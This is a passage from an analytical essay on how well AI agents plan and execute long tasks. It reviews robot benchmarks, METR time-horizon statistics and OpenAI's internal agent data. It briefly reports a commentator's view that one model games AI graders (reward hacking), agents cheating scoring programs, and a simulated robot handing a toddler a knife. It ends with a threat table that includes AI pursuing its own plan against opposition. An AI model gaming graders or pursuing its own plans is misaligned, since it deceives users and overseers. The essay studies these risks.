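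They then let Astra control the robot from start to finish. Astra first practised each task in other room layouts and kept its notes, but its weights did not change. On 14 tasks it averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned controller. The comparison favours Astra because the team picked tasks where Astra had done better in trials or the controller had scored close to zero. In their experience, improving Astra's tools helped more than rewording its prompts. For example, the gripper missed objects by centimetres when the program estimated positions from the image alone, and using measurements from the depth camera fixed this. Attempts took about 17 times as long as the events they simulated and cost tens of dollars each. The simulation also paused while the model worked out its next move, whereas a real robot's surroundings would keep changing.

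He and colleagues cite another test, in which Astra used notes prepared from the human demonstrations and completed 37 per cent of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a system built on a language model can't handle the physical world, though Astra needed an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, including preparation.

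A robot that decides to retry a failed step still needs to work out what to do differently. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a coffee filter that has slipped off the rim of a cup. Pushing down again may wedge it, so the robot has to lift it, line it up and lower it. The paper describes an add-on trained to turn such a diagnosis into changed movements. On BEHAVIOR, the complete correction system raised the completion rate only from 40.6 to 45.4 per cent. On a real robot making coffee, a simpler add-on that used the history of the failed attempt raised recoveries at one filter step from 14 to 94 out of 100.

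*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) also suggests that a good planner isn't enough. On five BEHAVIOR tasks, π0.5 alone completed 7 of 100 attempts. Two systems that used the language model Kimi K3 as their planner completed 14 and 37. Because the planner was the same, the difference must come from how the rest of each system supported and carried out the planner's decisions.

Humanoid robots show the same weakness. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a test in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid. The models practise each of ten tasks five times, then attempt it in ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. No model got any laundry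 into the washing machine, and the nine models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

### Choosing the steps or carrying them out

Household robots fail mainly at carrying out their subgoals. The models that never loaded the washing machine could cross a room, but their usual problem was grasping. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which new control software raised the same Astra model's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10. Planning and execution failures overlap, however, because working out why a grasp failed and how to change the next one is itself a small planning problem.

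These benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether a robot could work out the steps of an unfamiliar chore, because people demonstrate each BEHAVIOR task beforehand and most chores have familiar steps. The system in *Mind the Gap* did have to generate its own targets from experience, and choosing them was the bottleneck.

The robots' failures give little reason to worry less about risks that arise in software. An AI working in software doesn't have to grip objects, and a command that fails often returns an error message that explains why. A model that can't put a dish in a rack may still be able to carry out a long plan on a computer, so comparing it with a house cat confuses dexterity with planning. Physical limits matter more for harms that require physical work, such as work in a laboratory, but even then a person could do that work.

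A robot can also be dangerous without a long plan. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of the situation, but much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in it, often because they misunderstood the scene. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real home.

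## Measuring how long a task agents can finish, 2025 and 2026

Tests of agents on computer tasks show more clearly than robot tests how far an AI system can carry a plan. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

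A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR gets the number

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier.
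2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, typically with about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. An agent, meaning a model in a scaffold, makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

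The curve is logistic. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time,

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50 per cent horizon the odds are 1, so the left side is 0 and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80 per cent horizon the odds are 4, so t is shorter.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of the human time cuts the odds of success by a third. The model would therefore have a 40 per cent chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50 per cent horizon.

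The 50 per cent success rate is an average over different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. On the rest, the result varied from one attempt to the next.

### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1 and measured some of the models again. METR gives these 50 per cent horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

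| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after it had published these figures, so its current values differ somewhat.

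The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The new suite left the estimated doubling time for the whole period at 196 days, but it shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. Older models had shorter horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones, and recent models had longer horizons. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

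In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A month earlier Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would stay below about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were no longer reliable with its tasks.

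*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's results with a new task suite, TH2. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer, and also more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. A 40-hour working week would be at the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January, though she was forecasting results on the older suite.

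### How firm the numbers are

An agent's time horizon is easiest to measure when the test suite has many tasks it can do and many it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

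The human times are also uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, METR had no usable measurement for 29 per cent of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, since the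 people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, its times for the long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. The later rise from one hour to twelve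 is not affected. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### If every minute carried the same risk

In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over each further stretch of length h:

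p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent one.

The same arithmetic applies to a task of n steps if each step fails independently with probability ε and failures can't be repaired. Setting the chance of finishing, (1 − ε)ⁿ, equal to a required success rate q gives a longest task of about ln(1/q)/ε steps. An agent that fails one step in a hundred can finish tasks of about 69 steps with 50 per cent success, or 22 steps with 80 per cent. If it fails one step in a thousand, those lengths rise to 693 and 223. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) credits this argument to Sinha and colleagues and uses it to explain why horizons can grow exponentially. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can finish, but it looks like slow progress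 on a test of single steps, where accuracy might rise only from 99 to 99.5 per cent.

Opus 4.5 does not fit the half-life model. A horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent should go with one of 93 minutes at 80 per cent, and the measured figure was 27, a ratio of 0.09. The table compares the half-life model with the logistic curve that passes through both of Opus 4.5's horizons:

| Human time | Constant risk per minute | Logistic curve |
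|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict, and the curve predicts a higher chance of success on long tasks than a constant risk would.

### What the gap reveals

The risk of failure may fall as an agent works, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the problem or is good at repairing its mistakes. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that it probably does. If so, the gap would be evidence of skill at carrying out and revising a plan.

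*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the short tasks and the long tasks are different tasks. Suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half the tasks and 1 hour on the other half. The risk of failure is constant within every task, but averaged over both kinds, the agent's 80 per cent horizon is 41 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon is 194 minutes, a ratio of only 0.21. The agent still succeeds on 44 per cent of five-hour tasks, but nearly all of those successes are on tasks with the 20-hour half-life.

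A wider spread of half-lives lowers the ratio further. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a ratio of a quarter or less could come from tasks that each have a constant risk. If the ratio is below a quarter, the curve is also compatible with a risk that rises or falls during each task. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so users who want reliable results have to give it much shorter tasks, but we can't infer from the ratio how the risk changes as the agent works. People can also have a low ratio. Zhao cites curves that Hamilton fitted to the same kind of data, which would put the ratio at about 0.05 for people and between 0.15 and 0.28 for the best AI models.

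If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed together or fail together, much as GPT-5's did.

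Zhao's estimates for five leading models on the original suite are evidence against the idea that the risk of failure falls during a task. On Time Horizon 1.1, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results assume that one attempt's outcome doesn't affect another's, and that a longer task is like a shorter one extended in time. Even if those assumptions hold, the pattern may mean only that human time is an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent. Settling the question would require experiments that vary the length of a single task.

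### Whether half is good enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. Opus 4.5 met it on tasks of roughly five hours, but a company that wanted the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time had to limit it to tasks of about half an hour.

METR replies that it cannot accurately measure much higher reliability. To find a 99 per cent horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The estimate would also depend heavily on which curve is used. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve implies about 7 seconds.

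METR also points out that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If that holds, requiring more reliability mainly delays when agents reach a given task length. Opus 4.5's two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. The 80 per cent horizon rose quickly after Opus 4.5. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay highly critical of these forecasts, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours in early 2026, not far below Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon.

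Marcus's objection is strongest when a job allows only one try and nobody checks the result. It is weaker when a failure does little harm and is easy to spot, as when a programmer runs tests on an agent's code and discards what fails. Since agents either always or never complete many tasks, a user can also learn which ones to hand over, although retrying the ones they fail will seldom help.

### Handing the model the plan

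An agent may fail a long task because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake while carrying out the right ones, and METR's score doesn't distinguish between the two. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues isolated the second kind of failure by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. A model receives a list that pairs words with numbers. At each turn the prompt gives some of the words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If the total is 20 and the words stand for 7 and −3, the new total is 24.

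Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. The models also became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues traced part of this decline to the models' earlier mistakes, which made new ones more likely while they remained in the text the model was reading. Making the models bigger did not fix this problem, but letting them reason before answering reduced it and allowed them to carry out much longer tasks.

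For models that answered without reasoning, the experiment showed directly, without inference from a curve, that the risk of error rose during the task. This effect may help explain MAKER's success with a weak model, because none of its calls included a long history of errors. But adding numbers is an unusually unforgiving task, without the error messages that help a programming agent fix its mistakes.

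If execution alone can limit how far a model gets, as the experiment suggests, then a model that makes fewer execution errors will gain a longer horizon even if it is no better at finding subgoals.

### How much of the decomposition METR's tasks require

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. To finish such a task, an agent has to find new subgoals along the way instead of relying on a list of steps it wrote at the start. This makes METR's suite a harder test of decomposition than the Tower of Hanoi or a kitchen chore with familiar stages.

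METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, so that they are fair to people and agents alike. The person who writes a task therefore does part of the decomposition. Suppose a manager wants a company's website to "work better". Somebody has to find out what customers complain about, decide that slow pages matter more than the confusing menu, and settle how fast is fast enough. An agent's task might begin after those decisions, with an instruction to make one page load in under a second without breaking the existing tests. The agent still has to find out why the page is slow and what to change. But it doesn't have to decide what is worth doing, and it can check whether it has finished by measuring the loading time and running the tests.

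The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how many subgoals an agent needs. When METR announced its paper in 2025, it observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge and skill for single steps. On that view, a longer horizon means a longer chain of actions. But METR now notes that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. A model may need only three subgoals for a four-hour task that takes a person twenty. Some of the growth in horizons could therefore come from models taking bigger steps, and some from models making fewer mistakes.

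To help separate these explanations, researchers could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without an expert's plan. If the plan made little difference, the agents would already be finding adequate subgoals themselves, whereas a large difference would mean that decomposition was still limiting them. For now, a horizon of many hours is good evidence that an agent can find and complete workable subgoals once somebody has stated the goal and the test of success. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can do so when nobody has stated either.

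### Clean tasks and messy work

Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or endanger society, because the tasks are so unlike real work. He cites differences between the two that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgement. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few have a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin also calls the people METR timed a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers.

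METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It says the people it timed were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They started each task without background, like a new hire, so METR thinks they probably took longer than an expert would in their own job. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do what someone who knows the project can do in a day. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

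Witkin's criticism is strongest against anyone who reads a horizon as a length of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same complaint with figures from inside AI companies, and puts horizons on real research tasks there at a small fraction of what METR's trend would imply. But "almost nothing" goes too far. The task suite was equally unrealistic for GPT-4 and for the best models three years later, yet GPT-4 could handle only tasks of up to a few minutes, while the later models were too capable for the suite to measure.

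## Tests in which the agent must decide what to do, 2025 and 2026

In METR's original suite, somebody else writes the agent's goal and the test of success. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Researchers now have evidence from settings where some of this is unspecified, from games without instructions to the daily work of AI companies. Agents have done best when there is a definite right answer, even a hidden one, and badly when people have to judge whether the result was worth having.

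### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests to measure the gap between AI and human learning. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the aim. Suppose the screen shows a coloured block, some walls and a gate. By trying things, the agent might find that one key moves the block, that touching a certain tile changes the block's colour, and that the gate opens only for a red block. It can then set itself the subgoal of turning the block red before moving it to the gate.

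ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration and modelling among the abilities the games test. The agent has to get information by acting and use it to work out how the game behaves. People can solve all of the games, which rely only on basic knowledge that everyone has. The agent therefore can't fall back on a remembered guide, as Voyager probably could in Minecraft.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. An agent loses points if it needs many more actions than people do, so these figures are not the share of games completed.

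Astra got its 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the same software that other companies' models use. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management determines what a model can still see as the record of its actions grows, as HIPIF's folding did in the household tasks. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. This suggests that Astra's main problem with the standard harness was probably carrying out its plan and keeping track of what it had learned. But that is hard to separate from working out the aim, because an agent that loses the result of an early experiment can't draw conclusions from it later.

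In March, the scores looked like strong evidence that AI systems couldn't find their own subgoals in an unfamiliar world, but by September they were evidence that at least one system could. The games test this ability better than the planning puzzles with random names, which gave the models the full rules. But each game has one aim, chosen by its designer, and the agent can see when it has completed a level. When a manager wants a website to "work better", there is no predetermined aim for the agent to discover.

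### A fixed measure and a free choice of ideas

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Anyone can measure the training time, but the contestants have to decide what to change. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 successive improvements. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

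The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave the same task to six AI models. The models started from the March 2026 record, which was already highly optimised, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. At that price, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4 per cent. The agents were better value only on small budgets. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. Its estimates for the six models ranged from zero to $3,300.

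The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The agents therefore had less trouble finding something reasonable to try than proposing ideas good enough to improve a program that many people had already worked on. If an agent relied on an apparent gain that was only noise, it also failed to check its result adequately.

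### Results that people have to judge

The METR report by Kinniment and colleagues (20 November 2026) includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design.

Designing an evaluation requires a good deal of decomposition. To measure how well an agent recovers from mistakes, for example, the designer has to decide which mistakes matter, create situations in which they occur naturally, prevent the agent from passing by a shortcut, and find a way to tell a real recovery from a lucky one. A model could complete each of these steps and still produce an evaluation that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing.

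Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also writes that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both claims can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, an evaluation might be competently built but add nothing to METR's existing tests. On this reading, the models have improved a lot in a year but can't yet replace a researcher at this task.

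In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR had used a similar test called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which draws on a dataset of arguments that already have ratings (METR, 2026).

Rating an argument doesn't take a long series of actions, so a model can't fail by losing its place or clicking the wrong button. The task tests almost nothing but the ability to check reasoning, in a field where no program can test an argument for errors. An agent with an open-ended goal needs the same ability when it has to decide which of two plans is better supported.

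Evidence of this kind will probably remain limited, because people have to read every result and may disagree about it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

### Errands with unstated requirements

People often leave much of the goal unsaid when they ask for help with a personal errand. Someone who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting on Thursday afternoon expects it to notice that they collect their child from school at three and to plan around that, even though the request doesn't mention it.

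ShellBench tests agents on tasks like this. Its creators, who include researchers at the OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley, drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. The agent works among emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date and some of them phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, gives these results for leading models:

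| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Attempts that broke at least one safety requirement | 15.7% |
| Attempts that overlooked the need to collect a child from school, in the task that involved it | 79.5% |
| Attempts that recommended duplicate or incorrect payments, in a task about bills | 40.3% |
| Attempts that failed to recognise and hide a confidential token, in a task about handing over a laptop | 18.6% |

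About 10 per cent of the attempts that produced the right result also broke a safety requirement. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but when given each task three times under identical conditions, it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

Most of these mistakes look like failures to check. An agent with access to the account can easily pay a bill, but it first has to check that nobody has already paid it. The school run may also show a failure to propose a subgoal, since the agent has to realise that it should look for conflicts.

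The surrounding software also affected the results here, though generally less than the choice of model did. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, and one of Meta's models scored 56 per cent in Pi but 38 per cent in Claude Code. The researchers didn't test the models in some of the companies' own consumer products, where they may perform differently.

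Better reasoning doesn't guarantee a better understanding of a request. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted, which would be a case of reward hacking. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most feedback on the model has been negative.

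### Agents at work inside OpenAI

People at AI companies give agents real assignments all day, and OpenAI has published figures on how these turn out. The first set appeared in September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and an update followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The update gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

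| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

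Monitoring a run mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Launching one involves more checking and more work, because the agent has to get many settings right before it can see whether they work together. Neither task requires the agent to decide whether the run is worth doing. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, which is another failure of checking.

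Even an agent that usually fails can be useful. If it succeeds at 35 per cent of tasks that would take a researcher six hours, each attempt saves 2.1 hours on average, or about 1.6 hours if giving the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour. OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and 40 per cent of its staff.

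### How OpenAI estimated success

For the September report, an AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take and left out those whose outcome it could not determine. The November report used an updated method.

This procedure probably leaves out many of the most open-ended tasks, because it is much harder to check whether a proposed line of research was good than whether a program ran. The classifier can also be wrong. An agent that checks another agent's work may accept a plausible but false report of success. GPT-4 similarly approved most of its own invalid plans.

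The researchers' choice of tasks can bias the figures in either direction. If they learn what agents are good at and stop asking for the rest, success rises even if the agents stay the same. If they respond to better agents by handing over harder work, the measured rate can fall while the agents improve:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 tasks, 80% succeed | 100 tasks, 20% succeed | 50% |
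| After | 100 tasks, 90% succeed | 300 tasks, 30% succeed | 45% |

In this made-up example, the agents get better at both kinds of task, but their overall score drops. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly they are specified. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the work also became harder within each time range, OpenAI's figures understate how much the agents improved.

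The amount of human help also matters. In the six months covered by the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Someone who says "that's the wrong dataset" has done part of the checking, and someone who suggests a different approach has proposed a subgoal.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He compares these lengths with estimates based on METR's time horizons and the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41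 times as long for Google (about six hours).

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for errors in the agents' tools. The adjustment is fair for measuring how well an agent does with a clear task and working tools. But an agent with an open-ended goal has to resolve ambiguity itself, or notice it and ask, so the adjusted figure leaves out some of the failures that matter most for such goals.

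A large part of the gap may come from how people measure human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. Applying the full factor of ten would reduce the shortfall from a factor of 33 to 3.3 for agents at OpenAI and from 41 to 4.1 for those at Google, so both would still fall short of the estimate. Naam also grants that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress that he criticises, expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

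His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The success rates in OpenAI's November report fit this, but they also show that the answer depends on the level of reliability. A logistic curve of METR's kind can be drawn through each month's two success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two time ranges:

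| Task length at which the curve reaches | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these curves, the 50 per cent length doubled about every five months, while the 80 per cent length grew by only about a third in seven months. The calculation is rough, because it uses only two points for each curve and the 80 per cent lengths are far shorter than any task in the data. Still, it suggests that agents at OpenAI became much more likely to complete a hard assignment without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. By contrast, METR had found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grew at similar rates on its own tasks.

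Naam's data come from real work, so they show better than METR's what an AI company can hand to an agent today. They are less useful for measuring the agents' underlying ability, because the tasks change from month to month and researchers can step in. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on assignments from employees than on METR's original tasks, and people disagree about what the difference means. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

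### Who chooses the research

In its September report, OpenAI also sorted the output of researchers' agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

That fraction is a poor measure of how much agents decide, because OpenAI counted tokens. An agent that wrote a 500-token plan and then a 50,000-token program would use about 1 per cent of its output for planning, even if it had made every decision in the project. Researchers may also make decisions themselves that an agent could help with. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

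There is some direct evidence of weakness, however. TechRadar, reporting on the November update, says that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents already accounted for most of the working time, but people still chose the purpose of the work.

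## Which dangers depend on the ability

In Russell's coffee example and in Cohen and colleagues' proposal, the AI system makes the whole plan itself. Many of the harms that people fear require much less of it. A criminal may supply the plan, or the system may do damage in the course of a task that lasts a day. The table compares four dangers:

| Danger | Who breaks down the goal | Length of the plan | How soon feedback comes |
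|---|---|---|---|
| People use an AI system to do harm | People choose the aim and the stages, and the system works out the steps within a stage | Days or weeks | Quickly, from the computers under attack |
| An AI system uses harmful means to complete an assigned task | A person sets the task, and the system finds the subgoals | Hours or days | Quickly for single steps, but only at the end for the task |
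| AI systems speed up AI research | People set the priorities and give out assignments | Hours or days for an assignment, months for a project | Quickly for code, slowly for the value of an idea |
| An AI system pursues its own plan against opposition | The system alone | Months or years | Slowly, and opponents may mislead it |

### Misuse in which people set the plan

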